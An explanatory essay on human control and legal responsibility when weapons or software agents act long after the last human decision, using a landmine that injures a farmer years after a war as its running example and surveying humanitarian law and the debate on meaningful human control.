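# Human control and responsibility when an AI acts long after the last human decision: lessons from landmines

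## What does it mean for a machine to act long after the last human decision?

A landmine is an explosive charge placed in, on or near the ground that goes off when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. The explosion can come minutes or decades after someone places the mine, and nobody decides in between whether it should fire. Some newer machines share this gap. An autonomous weapon uses sensors to find and strike a target after a person has switched it on. A software agent, an AI program that pursues a task over time using the accounts, tools and permissions its owner gave it, can send a payment months after anyone last read its instructions. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about how much control people keep over such machines and who should answer for the results. Mines provide the longest record on both questions, because armies have used them widely and governments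 have tried to limit them by treaty since 1907.

### One mine, from laying to explosion

In an invented but ordinary case, a platoon commander in the last year of a war expects enemy infantry on a track between two fields and orders a soldier to mine it. The soldier buries a pressure mine, which fires when enough weight presses on its top. The war ends eight months later. Eleven years after that, a farmer on the way to her field steps on the mine.

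The commander and the soldier know most at the start. They know which enemy they expect, how the fuze works and roughly who else uses the track, and they can still choose another place, another weapon or none. Arming the mine takes a few seconds. The soldier can change his mind until he removes the safety pin; after that, anyone or anything heavy enough will set the mine off. The mine then stays the same while the front moves, the army posts the soldier elsewhere, the war ends and the farmer's family comes home. While the platoon holds the ground, it can fence the spot, mark it on a map or lift the mine again. Once it has withdrawn and somebody has lost the map, it can do none of these things. When the farmer steps on the mine, the soldier may be dead, and if he is alive, he does not know what is happening and cannot change it. The explosion ends the mine's active life, the period during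 which a deployed system can still act. If she had stepped a little to the left, that period would have continued until a deminer found the mine or its parts failed.

The last human decision is the last point at which a person chose to deploy, arm or continue a system before it produced the effect in question. Here that looks like the moment the pin was pulled, but a later choice to leave the mines live would also count, because it continues the system. If the platoon left with a good map and time to lift its mines, and the commander chose to leave them live, the commander's choice was the last human decision, and the soldier who dug the hole had no part in it.

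The same stages apply to a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area until its sensors detect a target and then dives on it. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. The stages also apply to a software agent with standing permissions, such as one an office manager sets up to reorder spare parts whenever stock runs low.

| Stage | Pressure mine | Loitering munition | Software agent |
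|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Commander picks the track and the enemy he expects | Commander picks an area, a time window and a type of target | Manager picks the task, the accounts and a spending cap |
| Arming | Soldier removes the pin | Crew launches it in search mode | Manager grants the permissions and starts it |
| Waiting | Years, usually unwatched; lifting it takes a map and a visit | Hours; an operator may be able to call it off if the design and the radio link allow | Weeks or years; an administrator can stop it, if anyone remembers that it is running |
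| Trigger | Weight on the plate | A radar signal of the right kind | A stock count, an e-mail, a date |
| End of active life | Explosion, clearance or decay | Strike, recall or empty tank | Somebody revokes the permissions, or they expire |

The three systems differ greatly. A mine fires once and stays where the soldier put it. The munition moves, so its user also does not know where it will strike, and the agent can act thousands of times. The time between the last human decision and the strike is short for the munition, but nine hours is long enough for an enemy crew to drive a mobile radar from a hilltop to a schoolyard. The manager can stop the agent with a few clicks, whereas a simple pressure mine like the one on the track has no remote switch, so somebody has to go back and lift it. The agent loses this advantage if the manager leaves the firm and nobody takes over her list.

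Armies have also used mines with unusually few limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, surveyed current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It found that, except for mines, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and armies typically aim them at missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians.

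### The terms and the law behind them

A weapon is victim-activated when the person or object it harms sets it off, and command-detonated when an operator decides to fire and sets it off at that moment. The same charge can be set off by a soldier with a wired switch or by a victim who hits a tripwire stretched across a path. The wound is the same either way, but someone looks before the charge fires only when it is command-detonated.

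A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that makes a system act. For the mine on the track, the profile is only a weight. Another system's profile might be the heat shape of a tank, or the radar signature, speed and direction of a type of vehicle.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To "engage" a target is to apply force to it. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses "select and engage", and the ICRC uses nearly the same words. British military doctrine, by contrast, long reserved "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. Governments have been negotiating a common wording under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), through its Group of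 Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) provisionally defines such a weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applies if a human operator set the parameters of the target.

The dispute over definitions continued into 2026. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. On 4 September, the CCW group reached consensus on the basic elements of a definition, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026).

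All these weapons fall under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful. Each duty depends on facts that can change. The soldier could reasonably judge that enemy infantry would use the track that week. He could not know that the person on it eleven years later would be a farmer, or that hurting her would bring no military advantage because the war was over, and by then nobody could cancel the attack.

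### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", now central to most of this debate, began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Commons' counterpart, the House of Lords, that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had suggested otherwise. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be entirely lawful if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

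The British campaign group Article 36, which works on the control of weapons, set the two statements side by side in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a machine that does everything else itself, so a government could keep its promise and still field the aircraft in the doctrine note. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*. It wanted the people responsible to have adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing each target and the likely effects, and to be accountable for the outcome. It also wanted a human operator to start the attack by a positive act.

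The group knew that some weapons, such as the anti-missile guns on warships, already fired on sensor readings alone. Defenders of those weapons said that the operator understood what the sensor responded to and controlled where, or for how long, it was switched on. The soldier who laid the mine on the track easily meets the first condition, since few fuzes are simpler than a pressure plate. He also chose where to put the mine, but he had no control over how long it stayed active.

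Article 36 (2016) later set out the two premises behind the phrase "meaningful human control". The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial. The group left open how substantial, and said it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure a debate, never as its conclusion. It did argue that, in environments of equal complexity, a longer period of independent operation means less control, because people come and go, the commander's aims may change, and the information behind the original decision becomes outdated.

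The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the phrase spread. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), counts at least nine states that raised human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting of experts and at least 27 that did so a year later. According to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), many speakers left out "over individual attacks", so one person might mean control over the weapon system and another control over each strike. Whether an army controls its mines depends on which of these is meant. It can have excellent control over them as equipment, with tested fuzes, trained engineers and accurate maps, and still have no say in whether a particular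 mine goes off under a particular person.

### Is a mine an autonomous weapon?

The ICRC considers mines a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison bases this view on how the strike happens. A person activates the weapon without knowing who or what it will hit, or exactly when, and the vehicle or victim then triggers it. This description fits a mine as well as it fits a drone. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) takes the same view in *What are LAWS?*, which lists anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions.

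Opponents of a new treaty on autonomous weapons have argued that there is too little evidence of harm from these weapons to justify one. The ICRC replied in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the CCW experts, that the evidence has long existed in the well-documented harm that "victim-activated weapons" do to civilians. That reply works only if mines and autonomous weapons apply force by the same process.

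Frank Sauer (2024), a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, draws the line elsewhere. In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, an article for War on the Rocks, he argues that a tripwire mine has no autonomy in the functions that matter. It is either off or on, and because it selects nothing, it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. He does grant a crude autonomy to anti-tank mines with sensors, such as the German PARM, which stands beside a road and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable across the road, and the mine measures how much light gets through. A car can cross safely, but a tank squeezes the cable hard enough to fire the weapon.

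The American directive does not settle whether a mine is an autonomous weapon. Its definition seems to include an armed mine, but the Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive's scope, along with unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance.

Sauer has a point about the tripwire, which holds no description of a target. If a weapon "selects" targets, some things that reach its sensor should not set it off. But this test puts his boundary between some mines and others. A buried anti-tank mine that a walking farmer is too light to trigger sorts objects by pressure, much as the PARM does. The PARM's sorting is hardly identification, since Sauer himself worries that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre could set it off. The ICRC's wide definition also has a drawback, because it puts a tripwire and a missile-defence system in one class although the dangers they pose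 to a passer-by have little in common. The wording the CCW experts provisionally chose in 2025 does not clearly settle the matter either. "Identify" seems to require more than a pressure plate can do, but the rule about target parameters excludes the argument that the soldier made the selection himself when he picked a fuze of a certain sensitivity.

### What the comparison rests on

We can draw lessons from mines for newer machines without settling that dispute, because both sides accept that no person reviews the trigger when the mine fires. Someone decided in advance what would count as a reason to act, and a later event met that condition. If enough time passes for circumstances to change in between, the farmer's case can recur with a radar signal or a stock count in place of her weight.

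A machine does not need to be intelligent to act long after the last human decision. The ICRC notes that an autonomous weapon can be technically rudimentary and need not use AI. Article 36 objects to saying that machines "follow the law". A weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process that a commander anticipated, and the legal judgement remains the commander's. Better sensors can narrow the set of things that trigger a weapon, and machine learning can make that set harder for its user to predict, but in both cases no person decides at the moment of firing.

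The comparison with mines does not apply to a missile that steers itself to a target a pilot has chosen, or to software that only recommends targets to an officer who then decides. Whether it applies to the parts-ordering agent depends on how the firm has set it up. If each order waits until a clerk has read and approved it, the agent resembles a command-detonated charge, and the history of mines has little bearing on it. If the clerk approves two hundred orders a day without opening them, a person still authorizes each order, but without the kind of control that Article 36 had in mind.

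## What would count as meaningful human control over such a machine?

Whether the soldier controlled the mine he buried on the track depends on what control requires, and campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have given several answers. Much of their work concerns machines that act too fast for people to intervene easily. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes cars and industrial robots that leave a person only seconds or milliseconds to step in. In the farmer's case, by contrast, there were eleven years in which to lift the mine, but nobody who knew about it was there to do it.

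### Article 36's four elements

In 2016 Article 36 divided control into four elements. Three develop its 2013 demands: accurate information for the user, a human decision to activate the weapon, and accountability. A weapon that operates for a long time may also need someone with the power to intervene later, and accountability should extend to the people who build the weapon or supply the intelligence. The fourth element is predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which responds as expected, rarely fails, does no harm when it fails, and works in a way its users can understand.

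The mine meets the conditions for meaningful human control quite well on the day the soldier lays it, because its plate is simple and the commander's information is fresh. When the farmer comes, the plate works as it did before, but the information is now false and nobody can intervene. The mine's reliability even adds to her danger, because a mine with a rusted fuze might not have gone off.

Control can shrink even when the machine stays the same because, as Article 36 points out, predictability depends less on the device than on how it interacts with its surroundings. A commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a small patch of land.

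The list sets no limit in hours or years and doesn't specify how much of each element is enough. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes a group of enemy vehicles one by one. This may be acceptable while the vehicles stay in a small area that the commander knows. If they spread out, he understands the situation less and eventually can no longer make a legal judgement about them, but the law does not fix the point at which this happens. The same problem arises if the vehicles stay put and the strikes continue for many hours. Article 36 fears that armies will then define "attack" so broadly that one legal judgement covers a long string of strikes. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* proposes controls before, during and after use as a safeguard. For the mine, these could be the choice of fuze, a guarded fence and clearance. In the farmer's case, only the choice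 of fuze remained in effect after the platoon left.

A stricter test comes from court rulings on control over people. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for the crimes of Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the crimes took place. Human Rights Watch and IHRC see this test, which requires power over the particular operation, as a model for weapons. Under it, a soldier loses control of a mine almost as soon as he has armed it. The test therefore puts a mine armed an hour ago, which the platoon beside it can still lift, in the same class as the mine under the farmer's foot, whereas Article 36's elements at least distinguish between the two.

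### A vague phrase and a legal minimum

Both readings fit the phrase "meaningful human control", and so do many others. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, found nearly as many readings of the phrase as writers on it. One government might require a person to approve every action of a weapon, another might accept a power to veto, and a third might count the original programming as enough control. She argues that breaking the phrase into elements helps, but shifts the disagreement to the meaning of terms such as "sufficient information".

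Crootof, a legal scholar, wants to keep the phrase "meaningful human control". States often agree on a loose principle first and work out its meaning later, as they did with the right to life, and a loose principle can also cover technology that nobody foresaw. The law of weapons already has such a principle, which forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Campaigners and the United States both accepted that rule, but when campaigners argued that it banned anti-personnel mines, the United States answered that it did not ban "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves.

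Crootof worries more about interpretations of meaningful human control that are too strict. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, listed three minimum conditions. The commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes since the planning, somebody must actively think about the attack with enough time to deliberate, and there must be a way to stop the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied that armies have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. Crootof adds that a guided missile may kill fewer civilians than a bomber with a pilot, and that some defences work only because they react before a person can.

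She therefore proposes a minimum standard: every attack must meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precaution, and no interpretation of "meaningful human control" may weaken those duties. A definition fails if it increases human control but puts soldiers and civilians in more danger.

The commander could argue that he respected this floor. When the mine was laid, he expected enemy infantry, weighed the risk to villagers and took what precautions he could. Crootof does not say how long such a judgement remains valid. The comparison with the rock hides this problem, because a rock lands within seconds, before a war can end or a family can come home. Time also changes which choice is safer. During the fighting, keeping a soldier at a switch beside the track exposes him to fire, so her floor may be a reason not to require it. After the war, lifting the mine puts a trained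 deminer at some risk but removes a much larger risk to the farmer.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why control should matter for responsibility, which a list of elements or a legal minimum does not. They draw on a theory of everyday action by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for what they do if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street but cannot make himself go out fails the first requirement, because he recognises a reason to act but cannot act on it. Someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons he responds to are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which its user acts, and turn the two requirements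 into conditions for the whole system of people, machines and rules.

Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of equipment separate a person from the effect. It has to register the facts that matter and behave differently when those facts, or its users' reasons, are different. Testing this means asking whether the system would register children if they were at the target, and report none if there were none. One image program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures lacked, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

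The mine uses weight much as that program used snow. In the week it was laid, nearly everyone on the track was an enemy soldier, so weight was a good stand-in for "enemy". After the war, weight on the track usually meant a farmer. Strictly speaking, the mine failed the test from the start, since it would have exploded under the farmer in the first week too. But the two philosophers also allow for control built into the surroundings. A driverless car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. By the same reasoning, a mine behind a guarded fence could track its users' reasons as long as the guards kept everyone else out, and would stop doing so when they left. The definition includes no such end date, and it does not specify whether the relevant reasons are those on the day the mine was laid or the day it explodes.

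The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, neither meets the condition. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot control his car when he crashes but chose to drink knowing he would drive.

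A mine meets this condition more easily than a modern weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a general can fully assess an autonomous drone, and they cite a list of things he would have to consider, from how well its software resists tampering to whether his staff could switch it off at once. The soldier only had to understand a plate and a pin. But his understanding was in the past by the time the farmer came, and the wording of the condition does not settle whether past understanding is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame, and that it requires that there always be people along the chain who are able and willing to prevent bad outcomes. If "always" covers the whole active life of a weapon, the soldier's mine fails the condition once nobody is left who can find it.

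They also accept the awkward result that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what he wants and he knows what it does. An army that mines a track to drive farmers off their land would therefore control its mines better, and for longer, than the commander who wanted to stop infantry for a week. The authors conclude that control is necessary for acceptable behaviour but does not guarantee it.

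### Near and distant reasons

The commander wanted to stop whoever came down the track that night, to hold the sector until reinforcements arrived, and presumably to protect the people whose fields lay on either side. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arranged such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a machine does. Near reasons are simple and immediate, such as the intention to steer right. Plans, such as getting home, are further out, and the norms and values of a society are the furthest.

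They developed the scale for cars. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a lorry. The car responded well to his immediate reasons, since it drove itself because he had told it to and would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. It did not respond to his more distant wish to arrive alive, because its sensors did not detect the lorry and it did not slow to a stop when he failed to respond to its warnings. The mine has the same fault in an extreme form. It still serves the most immediate reason for laying it, to hurt whoever steps there, long after all the broader reasons have gone.

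Time and complexity determine where a reason falls on this scale, but only relative distance counts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a rover on Mars that turns away from a crater about 14 minutes after an operator on Earth decides it should. They write that such a gap "does not compromise the scale". That is fair for the rover, because the operator will almost certainly still want to miss the crater 14 minutes later. The commander's intention was not that stable over eleven years. The scale shows which reasons lie behind others, but it does not measure whether anyone still holds them.

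*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system has to track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, and that it is morally problematic to build one that tracks the wrong kind. This helps with the mine because the soldier's intention when he laid it will never change, whereas the reason to hurt people on that track disappeared with the war. The paper also points out a problem with this requirement. If tracking is to help decide who is responsible, the reasons must belong to particular people, but many versions of consequentialism hold that real reasons are the same for everyone.

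A system also has to respond to the right people's reasons. In traffic, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include other road users among these people, since they don't want a crash either. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, holds that designers need ways to identify the relevant people, and treats control as a principle that guides design rather than a state that a finished product reaches. For the mine, the relevant people would include the farmer, who wants to get to her field. But when the mine was laid, she was one of many people who might come back, and no designer or soldier could have known what she would want eleven years later.

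### Graded control

The required control might vary with the situation, since a single standard seems too strict for some weapons and too loose for others. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three jobs a person must do: act as a safeguard when the weapon goes wrong, make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides about life and death. How much control these jobs require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column applies these levels to the track.

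| Level | Division of work | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A soldier sees infantry and fires a charge by wire |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Sensors report several groups and the soldier picks one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The charge waits for the soldier's consent |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | The charge fires unless the soldier stops it |
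| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals set beforehand | The buried pressure mine |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for guns that protect a ship or base against incoming missiles, or level 3 for attacks on known fixed targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless limits on space and time are tight enough that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. For the same reason, they reject the Dutch government's proposal to count careful planning before an attack as sufficient control. Planning may be enough for a fixed target such as a bridge, but the conditions that justified launching a weapon may change while it circles for hours over a populated area. They therefore treat the ability to loiter as a ground for stricter control.

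The Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets by itself inside a box the operator has drawn, is a borderline case. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could guide by laser, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The missile cannot loiter, so it is wasted if the box is empty, and the operator has to be convinced that there are targets in it now. A mine can wait in the ground without being wasted, so the person who lays it can act on a guess that someone will come eventually.

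Of the accounts so far, this one deals with time most clearly, but it doesn't specify how tight a time limit must be. It also assigns a level to each use of a weapon, though human control can decrease during that use. If the soldier with the veto dies or retreats while the charge stays live, a level 4 weapon becomes a level 5 weapon, though no one has changed a setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3 in a desert without civilians, but refugees may later start crossing that desert. A graded scheme therefore needs someone to recheck the level while the weapon is active.

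### Control exercised in advance

Three papers from 2026 deal more directly with people who shape what a machine does and then cannot intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates a person who is a necessary link in a decision from one who can correct a process that would otherwise run by itself. It extends the second role to people who settle in advance what a machine may do, as with a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. The paper calls this oversight "anticipatory". The soldier who chose the mine's fuze and location seems to fit this role. But the paper places such oversight in the period when the provider is still running the system. A car manufacturer can change the brake software after a bad accident, but nobody had that role for the mine after the platoon left.

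*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". It argues that "control" suits machines with little autonomy and amounts to micro-management, and notes that the Geneva talks have also moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, method and end state of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. This seems to demand less of the commander, but it relies on the subordinate to understand the purpose of the order. A sentry with orders to hold the track until relief arrives will stop shooting when he hears that the war is over, because he understands what the order was for. The mine was given no end state and could not have recognised one. Mission command also includes monitoring the situation as it develops, so somebody still has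 to keep watching.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers a civilian hacker who sets up an AI system and lets it run attacks. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, so the rule needs a human act with a beginning and an end. But while the system generates the individual attacks, the hacker is no longer doing anything that could be timed. The paper proposes measuring how much of an operation the person fixed and how much the system filled in. This measure is useful for software, but the mine shows its limit. The soldier fixed the place, the charge and the weight that would set it off. He left only the time and the victim open, but the farmer's injury depended on both.

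### What a 1% error adds up to

None of these accounts quantifies the effect of time. The following figures are invented only to show how that effect grows. A roadside weapon's sensor wrongly engages 1% of civilian vehicles, and five civilian vehicles pass each day. The weapon can fire repeatedly, and each vehicle faces the same independent risk. Each vehicle has a 0.99 chance of passing safely, so the chance of at least one wrong strike among *n* vehicles is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

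| Civilian vehicles per day | Time switched on | Vehicles exposed | Chance of at least one wrong strike | Wrong strikes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 day | 5 | about 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 30 days | 150 | about 78% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 year | 1,825 | almost certain | about 18 |
| 50 | 1 day | 50 | about 39% | 0.5 |

Only the time changes across the first three rows. The sensor is no worse on day 30 than on day 1, the traffic is the same, and everything the commander believed is still true, but the risk grows with exposure. A commander who accepted a 5% risk for one day has not thereby accepted a 78% risk over a longer period. If he expects an enemy column this week, the military gain does not grow along with the danger. Proportionality compares the two, so it may permit the weapon for a day but forbid it for a year.

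Better sensors give limited protection. To keep the risk of a wrong strike at 5% over 30 days, the sensor could wrongly trigger on only about one civilian vehicle in 2,900, and over a year only about one in 36,000. These figures also assume that errors are independent. If the same overloaded farm truck confuses the sensor every time, the risk depends on whether that truck uses the road, and the first day may be as dangerous as the thirtieth. A single mine can fire only once, so 18 strikes would take many mines. The chances of at least one wrong strike given in the first two rows would still apply to a single mine, as long as nothing else sets it off first.

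### When the facts change

In the last row, refugees return and civilian traffic rises from five vehicles a day to fifty. The chance of a wrong strike on a single day rises from about 5% to about 39%, although the sensor, location and order are the same. To hold the risk at 5%, the commander would now have to switch the weapon off after less than two and a half hours. The risk can rise this much even if the weapon has not been on for long, because the commander's traffic estimate, which was right when he made it, is now too low by a factor of ten.

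A weapon can have either problem without the other. A weapon left beside a busy road for ten hours exposes many people before any fact has changed, while a mine on an abandoned path may expose nobody for years, although everything believed when it was laid is out of date. A perfect sensor would solve only the first problem. A weapon that never mistook a car for an army lorry would still fire at an army lorry bringing food to the village after the ceasefire.

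Checking the facts regularly keeps the commander's information current, but it doesn't stop the risk from accumulating. Suppose he looks at the road every morning, finds it unchanged and leaves the weapon on. Each morning he makes a new last human decision with fresh information, and each time there is a 5% risk that the weapon will hit a civilian vehicle that day. After 30 mornings, the chance that it has hit at least one is still 78%. By Article 36's standards, he has far more control than a commander who switched the weapon on and left, but the people on the road are no safer unless his checks sometimes lead him to switch it off.

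How often a person needs to check the machine again depends on how fast the facts change. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives a formula for the expected time an AI system can work through tasks unsupervised before a person must intervene. The time is *T* = *B*/*μ*, where *B* is the margin between the system's present performance and the lowest acceptable level, and *μ* is the rate at which performance drifts downward. With a margin of ten percentage points and a loss of two points a month, the system can run for five months, or for two and a half if the drift doubles.

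The formula assumes a steady drift. Where random ups and downs dominate, the average time to failure is infinite in the paper's model, and only typical values such as the median are useful. Wars fit neither pattern well. On the track, enemy infantry remained a real possibility for eight months, and then a ceasefire removed the reason for the mine in a day. A yearly inspection would have come four months too late, so the commander would also have needed a rule that a ceasefire requires a new decision about every mine still in the ground.

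## At what moment must the human judgement be made: on deployment or on impact?

The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), a 1977 treaty, requires people to call off an attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. But the rule covers only "attacks", and lawyers disagree about when an attack with a mine takes place. If the attack was over when a soldier laid the mine on a track and walked away, he had nothing left to call off. If it took place when a farmer stepped on the mine eleven years later, the people bound by the rule had left long before.

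### Articles 49, 51 and 57

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against "the adversary", whether in offence or defence. When a soldier fires a rifle, his act and the violence happen almost together, so there is no need to decide which one counts as the attack. With a mine, the violence can come long after the soldier's act, and the definition does not mention timing.

Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, or that use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC includes weapons whose effects nobody can control over time in the last group. The same article contains the proportionality rule.

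Lawyers worried about uncontrolled effects before the treaty existed. According to *The Law of Land Mine Warfare*, the scholar Greenspan accepted mines that protect a defensive position or slow down a pursuer. He objected to mines that a raiding force leaves in enemy territory, because the raiders generally cannot ensure that the mines will not harm legally protected people.

Under the duty of precaution in Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify their target. During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could carry out the article's duties (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The British military manual now extends them to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. On that reading, a soldier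 who may choose when to pull the pin has his own duty to check the track first.

The same article contains the duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft explained that the people who launch an attack needed separate duties because the planners' observations may have been partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly since. The duty to cancel is useful only if somebody is still watching the target and can stop the weapon.

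### One road, four answers

In a hypothetical case, army engineers bury an anti-vehicle mine on a Monday in a road just inside enemy territory. A truck would set off the mine, but a person on foot would not. Only the enemy's supply trucks use the road. The engineers leave the safety pin in until Wednesday because their own raiding party still has to drive back over the mine. The next few convoys narrowly miss it. Then the front moves, the engineers lose access to the road, and the enemy switches to another one. A month after the mine was laid, refugees start driving farm trucks along the road. Three days later, one of the trucks hits the mine.

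| The attack takes place when | Date | Who uses the road | What the engineers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| a soldier lays the mine | Monday | Army trucks | Leave the pin in or dig the mine up |
| a soldier arms it | Wednesday | Army trucks | Disarm it, while they can reach the road |
| it endangers somebody | From Wednesday for army drivers, a month later for refugees | Army trucks, then refugees | For the refugees, only warn them |
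| it explodes | Three days after the refugees arrive | Refugees | Nothing |

The first answer has some support in a treaty. Under Amended Protocol II, the 1996 CCW protocol that restricts mines without banning them, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier puts a mine in place, as the ICRC points out. This has the advantage of placing the duty on someone who is there and can act on it. But on Monday the pin is still in and the mine cannot hurt anyone. If a family drove up on Tuesday, the engineers could take the mine away, and it would be odd to say that they had already attacked.

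The ICRC's wording fits Wednesday better. It holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the point from which the system needs no further human intervention to select and engage a target. With most mines the difference is small, because the soldier pulls the pin a few minutes after digging the hole. A larger problem is that on both days only army trucks use the road. If the legal judgement covered only the road as it was then, it would never include the refugees. The ICRC avoids this problem by treating activation as only the start of an attack that continues until the strike, so the duty to cancel also continues until then.

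The third answer comes from the 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which collects legal sources for war crimes cases. The passage reports a "general feeling" that there is an attack "whenever a person is directly endangered" by a mine. In the road example, the first attack would then come on Wednesday, when army trucks approach an armed mine. "Whenever" may also mean that another attack begins a month later, when the first refugees come near. This reading has the advantage of tying the attack to the people at risk. But the second attack would start without anybody doing anything, and article 57 requires a person who planned or decided upon it. The passage also doesn't specify how close to the mine somebody has to be.

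The explosion is the most natural date for the violence itself. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, comes closest to this view, although he writes about the duty to verify and does not date the attack. He argues that the duty concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Likewise, knowing that army trucks use a road does not settle whether a particular truck belongs to the army. Sari finds the same idea in the American military manual's instruction that attackers confirm they are about to hit the intended target.

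For the refugees that is the right question, but dating the attack to the explosion creates two legal problems. Nobody makes a decision at that moment, so article 57 either binds no one or prohibits every weapon that works this way. Article 49 also defines an attack as violence against "the adversary", and when the farmer stepped on the mine, the war had been over for more than ten years and there was no adversary left. On this reading there may have been no attack, in which case the rules meant to protect her would not apply.

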